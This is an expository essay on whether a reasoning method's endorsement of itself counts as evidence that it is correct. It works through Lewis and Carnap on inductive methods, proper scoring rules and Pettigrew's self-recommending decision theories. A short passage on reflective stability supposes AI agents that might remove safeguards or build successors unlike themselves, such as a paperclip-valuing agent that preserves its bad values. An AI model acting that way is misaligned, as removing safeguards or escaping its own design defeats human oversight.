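# Whether a reasoning method's endorsement of itself is evidence that the method is correct

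## What it means for a method to endorse itself, and why that might count as evidence

A reasoning method is a rule that takes evidence, premises or options and returns beliefs, conclusions or choices. Examples include long division, a statistician's rule for estimating a frequency from a sample, a system of formal logic, and an economist's theory of rational choice. People usually judge such a rule by comparing its results with something outside it. They can check a long division by multiplying back, and a weather forecast by seeing whether it rained.

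Most philosophical questions don't come with a check of that kind. If someone proposes a formal system for reasoning about them, a set of exact rules that turns arguments into conclusions about ethics or the nature of knowledge, nobody has the correct answers to test it against. Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* is a proposal along these lines. It offers candidate definitions of both terms as the groundwork for a framework that would show whether a given piece of philosophical reasoning had succeeded. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, an essay on what philosophical reasoning is, compares philosophy to a machine that can revise its earlier output. The machine may eventually settle on the right answer, but an onlooker never knows whether the current answer is final. One commenter on the essay proposed building a series of models of philosophical reasoning and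 checking them against each other and against human reasoning that the builders had held back. The reply was that the models might fail on whole classes of problems without anyone noticing, because nobody had yet realised that those classes exist.

We can test a method without an answer key by giving it the question of which available method, including itself, is best. A method is *self-endorsing* if, given this question, it ranks none above itself, so a tie for first place counts. It is *self-undermining* if it ranks a rival above itself. Some methods are neither because they cannot take the question as an input. Long division, for example, accepts only pairs of numbers.

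### Consistency, self-endorsement and correctness

Even small examples show that a system can be coherent, or approve of itself, without being right. It is easy to make the mistake of inferring correctness from either property.

A formal system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For example, ordinary logic with the added axiom that all swans are white is consistent, but the axiom is false, since Australia has black swans. Consistency is only a relation among a system's own outputs, so a consistent system can still be wrong about the world. The swan system also doesn't endorse itself, because it has no vocabulary for comparing methods.

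A method can endorse itself without being correct. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis borrows an example from an earlier book by S. F. Barker, in which someone asks a fortune-teller whether crystal-gazing is reliable. She treats this as an empirical question, looks into her crystal ball, and sees the word "Yes". Her method endorses itself, and it would have done so even if everything else she ever saw in the ball were false. In *On choosing how to choose* (2023), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives the example of a decision theory on which every available option is rationally permissible. Using that theory is one of the available options, so the theory permits its own use, but it also permits irrational acts such as walking into traffic to save a minute.

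Self-endorsement doesn't even guarantee consistency. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system that can express the sentence "this system is the most reliable one available" will prove that sentence. It will also prove the denial, but someone who looked only for the endorsement would find it. A method can also be correct without endorsing itself; long division is an example.

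### What "correct" means depends on the method

A method that forms beliefs is judged correct by how accurate those beliefs are. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. If it rains, a credence of 0.7 in rain is more accurate than a credence of 0.4. Because accuracy comes in degrees, anyone who calls such a method correct has to say how much error they will accept, or at least which other methods it must be more accurate than.

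A proof system is correct if it is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements. A sound system is also consistent, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. But a consistent system can be unsound, as the swan system is.

Decision theories are the difficult case. Under the standard theory, an agent should maximise *expected utility*, the average of an option's possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Pettigrew illustrates this with a patient who has one of two illnesses and a choice of two medicines. The patient's present state of health has a value of 3, and their credence is 0.4 in Illness 1 and 0.6 in Illness 2.

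| | Value if Illness 1 | Value if Illness 2 | Expected utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Medicine 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

The expected utility of Medicine 1 is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4, and that of Medicine 2 is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the theory selects Medicine 2. If the patient has Illness 1, they will end up worse off than before, but that doesn't show that Medicine 2 was the wrong choice given the information available. A decision theory is correct if it identifies which choices are rational, and the outcome of a single choice doesn't settle that.

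It isn't clear what does settle them. Many arguments in the field appeal to intuitions about particular choices or general principles. Pettigrew thinks such appeals tend to end in stalemate, with each side finding its own intuition stronger. *how to not do decision theory backwards* goes further and denies that intuitive verdicts on cases are data for a theory to fit. According to the essay, the verdict that one should choose an option is only the claim that decisive reasons favour it, so any justification has to come from the reasons.

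To get round the stalemate, Pettigrew treats a decision theory as a means to an end. People adopt one in order to get more of what they want, so it seems fair to ask how well it does that. But a theory might do well in some situations and badly in others, and weighing those results against each other is itself the work of a decision theory. Judging one theory by a rival's standards would beg the question against it, so Pettigrew has each theory do its own weighing. The appeal of this, according to Pettigrew (2025) in *Choosing from a point of view*, is that it provides an internal critique, made from a standpoint that the theory's own defenders have to accept. Lewis had earlier found the same circularity in methods for learning from evidence, because one needs a method to estimate anything, including how accurate the various methods are.

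### A pass is relative to the rivals and to the standard

The patient's choice also lets us apply the test to expected utility theory and Maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is best. Maximin selects Medicine 1, because its worst case is 3 and the other medicine's is 0. We then use each theory to judge which of the two the patient should use for this decision. Judged by expected utility, using expected utility theory is worth 6 and using Maximin is worth 5.4. Judged by the worst case, using Maximin secures 3 and using expected utility theory secures 0. Each theory therefore ranks first by its own standard, even though the two prescribe different drugs.

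Both of these passes are too easy. When the patient knows exactly which decision is coming, choosing a theory amounts to choosing a medicine, so any theory that scores options will give itself the top score. The test gets harder when the decision is still unknown and a theory has to rate its own performance across many possible problems. The result then depends on which problems one expects. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) found that theories that allow risk aversion undermine themselves under some expectations about future decisions, though they don't claim to have shown this for all expectations.

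Lewis defined a method's rating of itself as relative to a class of competing methods, a measure of accuracy and the evidence in hand, so a change in any of these can change the result. For example, suppose a forecasting rule returns a credence of 0.7 in rain, given this morning's barometer reading. One can use that credence to calculate the expected error of the rule itself, of a rival that always returns 0.5, and of another rival that returns 1 on a reading like today's. The plain error is the distance between the forecast and the truth, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, and the squared error is the square of that distance.

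| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected plain error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (the rule's own) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the standard is squared error, the rule passes, because by its own estimates its expected error is lower than that of either rival. If the standard is plain error, it passes when the rival at 0.5 is the only competitor but fails when the bold rival is included, because by its own estimates the bold forecast has a lower expected error. The barometer, the weather and the rule are the same in each case. A report that a method endorses itself is therefore incomplete unless it also states the standard and the rivals.

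### Agents that could act on the verdict

Some reasoners can change their own method if they judge it to be bad. A person can switch to a different way of forecasting, and a computer program may be able to rewrite its own decision procedure. An agent has *reflective stability* if it knows how its method works and is able to change it, but has no reason by its own standards to do so.

Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* uses a stricter version, under which the agent would build only successors that think as it does in the relevant respect. A satisficer, an agent that approves of any plan whose expected utility meets a fixed threshold, can satisfy the weaker version without satisfying the stricter one. It approves of building another satisficer, so it has no reason to change. But it may also approve of building an agent that always takes the best plan, as long as it expects the result to meet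 the threshold, so its design may not last.

Engineers can care whether a method endorses itself without caring whether it is correct. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties of an AI system would persist, because a safeguard does little good if the system has a motive to remove it. But bad properties can persist too. Yudkowsky's standard example is an agent that values only paperclips and therefore builds only successors that share that value. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes the same point about choice, arguing that an artificial agent with a bad decision theory would not necessarily fix it.

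### Weighing the verdict as evidence

None of this shows that self-endorsement is worthless as evidence. A symptom can be good evidence of a disease even though some healthy people have it. The usual way to measure such evidence is with odds. Someone who thinks a method 10% likely to be correct gives odds of 1 to 9, and on learning that the method has passed the test they should multiply those odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which says how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

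odds of correct, given a pass = prior odds of correct × P(pass if correct) ÷ P(pass if incorrect)

How strongly a pass supports a method depends on how often correct methods pass and how often incorrect ones do. If, to use invented numbers, correct methods pass 99% of the time and incorrect ones 50%, the ratio is 1.98, and a pass raises a 10% probability that the method is correct to about 18%. If incorrect methods pass 95% of the time, the ratio is about 1.04, and a pass raises the probability only to 10.4%. With those same rates, an incorrect method would be five times as likely to fail as a correct one, and a failure would lower the probability from 10% to about 2%. Lewis and Pettigrew both think that failing is stronger evidence than passing, and this arithmetic would support them if the real rates are similar.

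The ratio can also fall below 1, in which case a pass counts against the method. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives an example. Among a wide class of formal systems strong enough to do arithmetic, only the inconsistent ones prove their own consistency.

Pettigrew argues that a correct decision theory would always endorse itself. If a theory's verdicts are all right, and one of them is that using the theory is irrational, then it is irrational to use a theory that is right about everything, which he finds absurd. He sets aside theories too complicated for their users to follow, but real reasoners can't always ignore that difficulty, and for them a correct method might well rank an easier one above itself. He has since raised the worry that every available theory may undermine itself when an agent's choice affects how likely the various states of the world are. If so, and if the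 correct theory is among them, then failing to endorse itself in those cases would not distinguish a bad theory from the correct one.

The pass rate of incorrect methods is probably harder to estimate. Very permissive methods usually pass, because a method that excludes little is unlikely to exclude itself. Designers also affect the rate, since someone who knows about the test can discard every draft that fails it, and the method they publish would then pass whether or not it was any good. Nobody has a census of reasoning methods, so both rates have to be estimated by examining particular methods and seeing why each one passed or failed.

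## Carnap's inductive methods rate their own accuracy

An inductive method is a rule that turns evidence into credences, which one can use to estimate quantities. To estimate a racehorse's speed, for example, one multiplies each possible speed by its credence and adds up the results. Lewis observed that a method's accuracy is also a quantity, with a definite value that depends on how the world is. So one can use a method to estimate the accuracy of every available method, including itself.

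Someone choosing a method would like the most accurate one, but they could identify it only if they already had the answers they wanted the method for. They have to settle for the method with the highest estimated accuracy, and the estimates vary with the method that produces them. Lewis compared this to a situation in which *Consumer Reports* and *Consumer Bulletin*, two magazines that rank products, also rank consumer magazines. Readers would need to have picked a magazine already before they could look up which one to pick. (The philosopher Adam Elga later used the same comparison in the debate about disagreement.)

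Lewis called a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. Immodesty is self-endorsement with accuracy as the standard.

David Lewis thought that immodesty, a method's rating no other method above itself, is not enough reason to trust the method, since a crystal ball could assure a crystal gazer that crystal-gazing works. But he thought that a lack of immodesty is a good reason for distrust. Suppose *Consumer Bulletin* lists *Consumer Reports* as a best buy and itself as unacceptable. A reader who trusts the *Bulletin* completely has to follow its ranking and give up the *Bulletin*. Someone who trusts an inductive method and wants accuracy is in the same position if the method rates a rival as more accurate. They should switch to the rival, and if it rates a third method higher, switch again, until they happen to reach an immodest method.

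Lewis therefore concluded that immodesty is necessary for stable trust but not sufficient for a method to be adequate. Any immodest method deserves more trust than any method that is not, but choosing among immodest methods requires other grounds. The requirement eliminates nothing if every otherwise acceptable method is immodest, and it settles the choice if only one is. To find out how much it helps, he needed a family of methods simple enough for him to count the immodest ones.

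### A family of methods that differ in caution

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who tried to construct a logic of inductive reasoning, had described such a family in *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952). Each member has a number, λ (lambda), which measures how cautiously it learns from experience. Imagine an urn containing red and blue balls. The method adds to the real sample an imaginary sample of λ balls, half of them red and half blue, and its credence that the next ball is red is the proportion of red in the two samples together. With *k* colours instead of two, the imaginary sample contains λ/*k* balls of each:

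credence that the next ball is red = (reds drawn + λ/*k*) ÷ (balls drawn + λ)

Suppose someone has drawn eight balls, seven red and one blue. The method with λ = 2 adds one imaginary ball of each colour, which makes eight reds out of ten, so its credence that the next ball will be red is 0.8. The method with λ = 8 adds four of each, which makes eleven reds out of sixteen, or about 0.69. The method with λ = 0 adds nothing and repeats the observed frequency, 0.875. These differences shrink as the real sample grows. After 700 reds and 100 blues, even the method with λ = 8 gives 0.871.

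The choice of λ matters a good deal when samples are small, and Carnap's other requirements don't determine it. Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, regarded this choice as the main unsolved problem in Carnap's programme, so a test that picked out one value of λ would have been an important result.

Lewis scored the methods with a measure he took from Carnap. Each method estimates the proportions of the colours in the urn from a small sample, and its inaccuracy is the average squared error of those estimates over all samples of that size. Under this measure, the best λ depends on how lopsided the urn is. A higher λ helps protect a method from being misled by a fluke in a small sample, but it also pulls every estimate towards an even split. That pull adds little error if the urn is close to even, but a lot if nearly all the balls are red.

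The measure of lopsidedness in his equations is the sum of the squares of the proportions. For two colours, this sum is 0.5 if the urn is evenly split and 1 if all the balls match. If *L* is a method's estimate of the sum, the method that it rates as most accurate has

recommended λ = (1 − *L*) ÷ (*L* − 1/*k*)

The size of the small samples cancels out of the algebra, so it makes no difference to the result.

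In a very large urn, *L* is just the credence that two further balls will match. For the method with λ = 2, after seven reds and a blue, the credence in two more reds is 0.8 × 9/11 and the credence in two more blues is 0.2 × 3/11. The total is 0.709, and the recommended λ is 0.291 ÷ 0.209, or about 1.39. By its own estimate, then, the method is a little too cautious. The same calculation for some other members of the family gives:

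| λ of the method | Credence that the next ball is red | λ it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 0.688 | 4.23 |

Only the method with λ = 1 recommends itself. Bolder methods recommend ones more cautious than themselves, and more cautious methods recommend bolder ones. Lewis proved more generally that, for any description of a sample, exactly one of Carnap's methods is immodest under this measure.

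This test leaves one acceptable method for each body of evidence, but that method changes as the evidence comes in, so the test solves less of Carnap's problem than it first seems to. For a very large urn, the immodest method has λ = 0.8 if the ninth ball is red and λ = 3.5 if it is blue. Anyone who trusted the method with λ = 1 because of this test would have to abandon it one draw later. Trust based on the test is stable only in the sense that a person has no reason to switch methods while the evidence stays the same.

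### When the immodest method is the wrong one

The second part of the theorem raises a worse difficulty. When the sample is empty, or everything in it belongs to one kind, the immodest method is the one with λ = 0, which philosophers call the straight rule. After one red ball, it gives a credence of 1 that the next ball is red. With no evidence, it gives a credence of 1 that any two balls in the urn have the same colour. Lewis thought that trusting the rule in these cases is unreasonable if anything is.

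Suppose someone draws two balls from a very large urn and both are red. The method with λ = 2 then recommends λ = 1.5, which recommends 1.1, which recommends 0.79, and so on towards zero. Every method with λ above zero recommends a less cautious one, so the series can end only at the straight rule, where λ = 0. After two red balls, the straight rule assigns probability 1 to the whole urn being red, so the expected error of its estimates, by its own calculation, is zero. It therefore endorses itself because it is overconfident, which is also why it is unreasonable to use.

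If only Carnap's methods are acceptable, only immodest methods are acceptable, and the straight rule isn't acceptable, then someone with an empty or uniform sample has no acceptable method left. Lewis considered several responses:

- One could accept the conclusion. He pointed out that it is a harsher scepticism than the usual kind, which holds only that there is no good reason to adopt any particular method. Here there would be a good reason against adopting each of them, and he took that as grounds for rejecting the argument.
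- One could replace his formula for the squared error, which is an approximation, with an exact one. He reported that this leads to the same result.
- One could stop requiring immodesty. He refused, because people who want accuracy and trust a method can't justify ignoring its advice to switch.
- One could look for better methods outside Carnap's family. He thought this might work, since Carnap's reasons for excluding other methods were not conclusive.
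- One could measure accuracy differently. He preferred this option, since Carnap had used the squared-error measure without arguing for it.

He defended the last option by arguing that a new measure would easily remove the problem, which he thought was itself a fairly good reason to drop the old one. That is a sensible way to look for a measure, but it means that the judgement against the straight rule came before the choice of measure and wasn't based on any method's estimate of itself. If someone adjusts the measure until the acceptable methods pass, passing is no longer independent support for those methods.

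### Spielman's objection and Lewis's reply

Spielman argued that the theorem rests on a conceptual error in how Lewis set up the equations. He claimed that correcting the error shows all the admissible methods in Carnap's family to be immodest, which makes the criterion "of no value". Lewis (1974), in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, described the correction as a remedy for his own problem. The correction is to leave out of the estimate any accuracy or inaccuracy that a method would have in circumstances the evidence has excluded. He accepted that with this change all these methods are immodest on any evidence.

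The urn shows why the change matters. After seven reds and a blue, the method with λ = 2 raises its estimate of how lopsided the urn is. Lewis's original measure then scores each method on fresh samples from this urn, as though its user had not seen the first eight balls, even though the person choosing a method has. Someone with no earlier draws from a lopsided urn does better with a less cautious method, so the λ = 2 method recommends one.

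Suppose we score the methods only on samples that include those eight balls. Whatever the further draws are, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error, by a method's own credences, is the average that the method itself calculates from all the draws. The method would give that average as its estimate, so it can't rate any rival higher. This is as true of λ = 1,000,000 as of λ = 2, even though the method with λ = 1,000,000 hardly learns at all, with a credence of 0.500003 in red after seven reds out of eight.

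In the 1971 paper, Lewis had already considered averaging over only those samples that include the evidence in hand. He thought the change was reasonable but didn't solve the problem, because when there is no evidence it excludes no samples, and the straight rule would still be the only immodest method. Spielman's theorem implies that all the methods are immodest in this case too, so the two proofs appeared to contradict each other. According to the abstract of the reply in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, the proofs differ because Lewis and Spielman used slightly different measures of accuracy.

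It may seem surprising that a slight difference in the measure could reverse the result for a whole family of methods. But with an empty sample the methods fail Lewis's test by very little. For an urn of *N* balls, his equations reduce to

recommended λ = λ(*N* − 1) ÷ (*N* + λ)

In an urn of 100 balls, the method with λ = 2 recommends λ = 1.94, and in an urn of 1,000 it recommends 1.994. As the urn grows, each method comes closer to recommending itself.

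These small margins also weaken the argument that one should keep switching. For the urn of 100 balls, with methods scored on samples of ten, the method with λ = 2 estimates that its own expected squared error is only about 0.01% higher than that of the method it recommends. If a person switches, the new method recommends λ = 1.89, and further switches lead towards the straight rule. But the original method estimates that the straight rule's squared error is about 19% higher than its own. Each switch is reasonable for a person who cares only about accuracy, but the original method fell short of rating itself best by so little that this is hardly evidence of a defect in it.

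When the sample is empty or uniform, neither version of the test gives useful evidence for choosing among Carnap's methods. Suppose that one of them is correct and that it isn't the straight rule. Under Lewis's original measure, the correct method is certain to fail, so any method that passes is wrong. Under Spielman's measure, correct and incorrect methods both pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds that a method is correct.

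### Measures that make every credence immodest

Both papers used squared error and differed over how to apply it. The choice of penalty can also decide the result, as it did for the forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain, and a little algebra explains why. If someone's credence in rain is *p*, the expected penalties of a forecast *x* are:

expected squared error = *p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

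expected plain error = *p*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*x*

The expected squared error, calculated from a credence *p*, is lowest when the forecast *x* equals *p*, so every credence has a lower expected squared error by its own calculation than any other forecast. The expected plain error falls steadily as the forecast rises if *p* is above 0.5, so it is lowest at a forecast of 1, and it is lowest at a forecast of 0 if *p* is below 0.5. Under plain error, the only credences that pass are 0, 1 and 0.5, and at 0.5 all forecasts tie.

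A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a penalty to a credence once the truth is known. It is *strictly proper* if, when expected penalties are calculated using any credence that obeys the laws of probability, that credence has a lower expected penalty than every alternative. It is weakly proper if alternatives can tie with that credence but never do better. Squared error is strictly proper, and absolute error isn't even weakly proper.

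Strict propriety thus requires every coherent set of credences (one that obeys the laws of probability) to be immodest with no ties. As Pérez Carballo explains in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, the usual case for it relies partly on the claim that any coherent set of credences could sometimes be the rational one to have. Combined with Lewis's point that a rational person can't keep credences that rate an alternative higher, this claim implies that a good measure never makes coherent credences do so.

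That argument doesn't quite establish strict propriety. A tie gives nobody a reason to switch, so Lewis's point excludes only measures under which an alternative does better. Campbell-Moore and Levinstein, in *Strict Propriety is Weak*, agree that the main argument supports only the weak version, but they show that two further assumptions yield the strict one. The measure must be truth-directed, so that moving a credence closer to the truth always improves its score, and additive, so that the score for a set of credences is the sum of their individual scores. Plain error meets both assumptions and only weak propriety excludes it, so the argument still depends on the premise that coherent credences shouldn't rate an alternative higher.

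Philosophers who accept this argument use immodesty to choose the measure. All coherent credences are immodest by that measure, so testing them for immodesty can't distinguish between them. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain passes the test, as does one with a credence of 0.1 on the same evidence and one who is certain of rain for no reason, so the likelihood ratio is again 1.

One could choose a strictly proper rule without assuming that rational credences are immodest. For example, an employer who wants honest forecasts has reason to pay forecasters by such a rule, because under plain error, a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 would do best by reporting certainty. But every coherent credence is still immodest under a strictly proper rule, so immodesty is just as uninformative as before.

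Squared error can still count against credences that break the laws of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't. Their total squared error is 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would give errors of 0.32 and 0.72, which are lower in both cases. But one can find this fault by comparing the errors, without using the person's own credences to estimate anything.

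## Expected utility theory and its rivals choose among decision theories

A person can use a decision theory to choose which decision theory to use, although the theory makes no estimates and so can't estimate its own accuracy as an inductive method can. Pettigrew treats this choice as an ordinary decision whose options are the decision theories. The person doesn't know which problem they will face later or which state the world is in. For a given problem and state, the value of a theory is the value of the option it would lead them to pick. He calls a theory *self-recommending* if it permits choosing itself in this higher-order decision.

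Any calculation requires specifying which problems might come up. Pettigrew mostly considers problems with two options and two possible states, so four utilities describe each problem. He assumes that each utility lies between 0 and 1, that all such problems are equally likely, and that the problem gives no information about the state. A theory may permit both options, so he adds a tie-breaker that determines which one the person would take.

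### Why expected utility theory permits itself

Expected utility theory meets its own standard at least as well as any rival does, whatever problems a person expects to face. In any single problem, it picks an option whose expected utility is at least as high as that of the option a rival would pick. Before the person knows the problem, the expected utility of using a theory is the average expected utility of the options it would pick, weighted by the probability of each problem. Expected utility theory's average is therefore at least as high as any rival's.

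Pettigrew and colleagues add that any rule with a positive probability of departing from the theory's choices has a strictly lower average. The result also holds when the problem is evidence about the state, provided the person updates on it. But the proof requires that the person's choice has no bearing on the state, and Pettigrew leaves open whether the causal and evidential versions of the theory, which drop this assumption, would pass.

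The argument builds on a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility, and updates in the standard way, never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before a decision. Suppose that the patient choosing between two medicines can first take a free test that identifies the illness. Their best option without the test has an expected utility of 6, but with it they would take whichever medicine suits the illness, for an expected utility of 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 10 = 9.6. Later writers replaced the known decision with a range of possible ones and used the result to score credences, which led them to the strictly proper scoring rules. Pettigrew instead holds the credences fixed and scores the decision theories.

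### Risk-weighted theories rate other attitudes to risk above their own

If every unit of some good is worth the same to a person, expected utility theory requires them to prefer a coin toss for 3 units or nothing to a guaranteed 1 unit. Many people would rather have the guarantee. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed *risk-weighted expected utility theory* to allow for such preferences. One starts with an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight. In expected utility theory, the weight is the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak's theory first puts this probability through a risk function *r*, which represents the person's attitude to risk and rises continuously from 0 to 1. With two outcomes,

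value = worse outcome + *r*(probability of the better outcome) × (better − worse)

If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the coin toss is worth 0 + 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so the person takes the guaranteed unit. Exponents above 1 represent risk aversion, and exponents below 1 risk-seeking. An exponent of 1 gives expected utility theory.

This theory can fail to permit itself, even though it picks the option it values most in every problem. The reason is that risk-weighted values don't average across problems, since an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among everything else that might happen. *Self-recommending decision theories*, the blog post in which Pettigrew first proposed the test, gives a small example. Someone with the risk function *p*² will face one of two equally likely problems, and the two states are also equally likely.

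| | State 1 | State 2 | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, option A | 3 | 6 | 3.75 |
| First problem, option B | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Second problem, option A | 4 | 19 | 7.75 |
| Second problem, option B | 7 | 9 | 7.5 |

The theory picks A in both problems. Before the person knows which problem they will face, picking A in both gives equal chances of 3, 4, 6 and 19, which the theory values at 4.875. Picking B in both gives equal chances of 2, 7, 8 and 9, which it values at 5.125. The difference comes mainly from the 19. Within the second problem, the 19 has a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 0.25. Over both problems, its probability is halved to 0.25, but its weight is quartered to 0.0625.

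Two problems with carefully chosen numbers don't show much about the theory in general, so the 2023 draft considers the whole range of two-option problems. With a credence of 0.3 in the first state, Pettigrew obtained these results:

| Exponent of the risk function | Exponents it rates above its own | Does it rate expected utility theory above itself? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.1 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.03 | Yes |
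| 1 | None | It is expected utility theory |
| 1.5 | 1.05 to 1.5 | No |
| 2 | 1.2 to 2 | No |

A risk-averse person therefore gets advice to be less risk-averse, but not to become risk-neutral. Following the advice repeatedly can also leave the person with a level of risk aversion they didn't originally prefer to their own. Someone with an exponent of 2 rates 1.5 above 2, and someone with an exponent of 1.5 rates 1.1 above 1.5, but the person who started at 2 doesn't rate 1.1 above 2. The same thing happened with Carnap's methods when the sample was empty.

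These results come from computing particular cases, and Pettigrew has not proved that every non-neutral risk function fails. In the draft's successor (*Theory and Decision*, October 2025), Pettigrew and colleagues extend the calculation to nine credences, fifteen exponents and 25 ways of spreading probability over the problems. In every combination, some other rule ranked above the theory's own rule by the theory's own standard.

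### A bet at an unknown price

A single bet shows how the mismatch arises. Pettigrew uses a similar bet in his lectures, but the figures here are new. The bet pays 1 with probability 0.8, and its price is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent who knows the price and has the risk function *p*² values buying the bet at 0.64 minus the price, because 0.8² = 0.64, so they will buy at any price up to 0.64.

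Now suppose that the agent has to set a ceiling *x* before learning the price. The worst outcome is to pay *x* and lose. Starting from −*x*, the weighted improvements up to zero add *x* − 0.2*x*² + 0.013*x*³, and the weighted gains above zero add 0.64*x*² − 0.427*x*³. The total is

value of a ceiling *x* = 0.44*x*² − 0.413*x*³

This is highest when *x* is about 0.71.

| Ceiling | Rule that sets it | Risk-weighted value |
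|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | The agent's own | 0.0719 |
| 0.71 | An exponent of about 1.5 | 0.0739 |
| 0.80 | Expected utility theory | 0.0700 |

By its own measure, then, the agent's rule is slightly too cautious, though still better than risk neutrality. When a purchase at 0.64 is considered alone, winning is the better of two outcomes. When the purchase is part of a plan, winning at that price ranks below winning at any lower price, and the squared function gives an improvement more weight if the person is likely to do at least that well.

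If the probability of winning is 0.3, the result is reversed. The agent buys at known prices up to 0.09, but the value of a ceiling is now −0.61*x*² + 0.103*x*³, which is negative for every ceiling above zero. By the rule's own measure, the agent would do best never to buy, so the rule is too bold. Pettigrew also found that, for bets of this kind with a credence of 0.3 and various expectations about the price, an agent with exponent 2 rates the more risk-averse exponent 2.1 above their own. When the range of problems was wider, the agent preferred milder risk aversion. A person can therefore learn from the test that their attitude to risk is wrong without learning in which direction to change it.

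At a credence of about 0.73 (exactly √3 − 1), the two tendencies cancel. The agent's own ceiling of 0.54 is then also the best one, so the theory passes for this bet. Pettigrew says in his lecture handout that with a uniform price every risk function except the neutral one fails, whatever the credence. The calculation gives one exception, which holds only at that exact credence.

### Any failure of Independence is enough

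Pettigrew and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on a particular risk function. It uses two preferences that the economist Maurice Allais noticed in many people. They prefer £1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. Expected utility theory forbids this combination, and many people who want a more permissive theory want one that allows it.

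Suppose a theory does allow it, and consider a choice between £1 million and an investment that pays £5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. If the theory favours investing, suppose a person has an 11% chance of getting this choice and an 89% chance of simply receiving £1 million. Planning to invest is then equivalent to Allais's first lottery, and planning to refuse guarantees £1 million. The theory favours planning to refuse, although it would favour investing if the choice arose.

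If the theory favours the £1 million instead, imagine that the person receives nothing in the other 89% of cases. The plan to invest now gives a 10% chance of £5 million and the plan to refuse gives an 11% chance of £1 million, so the theory favours the plan to invest. Whichever it recommends in the choice itself, there are expectations under which it recommends planning to do the opposite. (If it is indifferent, a small bonus on one side usually restores the conflict.)

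The principle at work is *Independence*, which says that if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Pettigrew and colleagues show how to turn other failures of Independence into cases of self-undermining. Conversely, a theory that obeys Independence does not undermine itself, provided it ranks all options consistently and there are only finitely many possible problems. Replacing a plan's choice in one problem with the option the theory ranks highest there never makes the plan worse, so the theory's own choices make up a best plan. For theories that rank options consistently, the test is therefore very close to a test of Independence when the possible problems are finite in number.

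### Rules for people without precise credences

Some philosophers think that weak evidence justifies only a set of credences, not a single one. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person's set might then include every credence in black from 0 to 2/3. Γ-Maximin tells them to calculate each option's expected utility by every credence function in the set and to pick the option whose lowest figure is highest. Pettigrew and colleagues apply it to two choices, based on an example by Daniel Ellsberg:

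| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, option E | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| Choice 1, option F | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| Choice 2, option E | £11 | £1 | £11 |
| Choice 2, option F | £0 | £10 | £10 |

Γ-Maximin selects E in the first choice and F in the second, because the probabilities of winning £10 are known. Suppose the person thinks they are equally likely to face either choice. For every colour of ball, Γ-Maximin's picks pay £5 on average, and the opposite picks pay £6. Γ-Maximin therefore rates the opposite plan above its own.

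In the 2023 draft, Pettigrew reported that five rules for sets of credences (Γ-Maximin, Γ-Maxi, Global Dominance, E-Admissibility and Maximality) failed for at least some sets. The only rule that always passed was to take the midpoint of the set and maximise expected utility. Defenders of imprecise credences dislike this rule because it makes the imprecision irrelevant to action.

The 2025 paper reaches a milder conclusion about E-Admissibility and Maximality, which permit some of the ways of following them. E-Admissibility permits any option that is best according to at least one credence function in the set, and Maximality forbids an option only if some single alternative is better according to all of them. In Ellsberg's choices, E-Admissibility permits each of the four options when considered separately. But E in the first choice is best only if the probability of black is at most 7/30,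 and F in the second only if it is at least 13/30, so planning to pick both is not best according to any credence function. E-Admissibility forbids that plan if every function in the set gives both choices a positive probability and treats which choice arises as independent of the colour. It typically also forbids choosing at random among the permitted options.

In his lecture, Pettigrew calls a theory *strongly* self-undermining if it forbids every way of following it and *weakly* self-undermining if it forbids only some. Weak self-undermining is less damaging. People who use E-Admissibility can avoid it by always acting on one credence function, but then they behave like expected utility maximisers.

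### Cheap passes and strict theories

Some rules use no probabilities. Maximax picks the option with the highest best case, and a Hurwicz rule scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. In the 2023 draft these rules pass, as does Maximin, but only because they rank all decision theories equal, including themselves. If utilities run from 0 to 1, some possible problems have a state in which every option yields 0, so every decision theory has the same worst case, 0. Every theory also has the same best case, 1.

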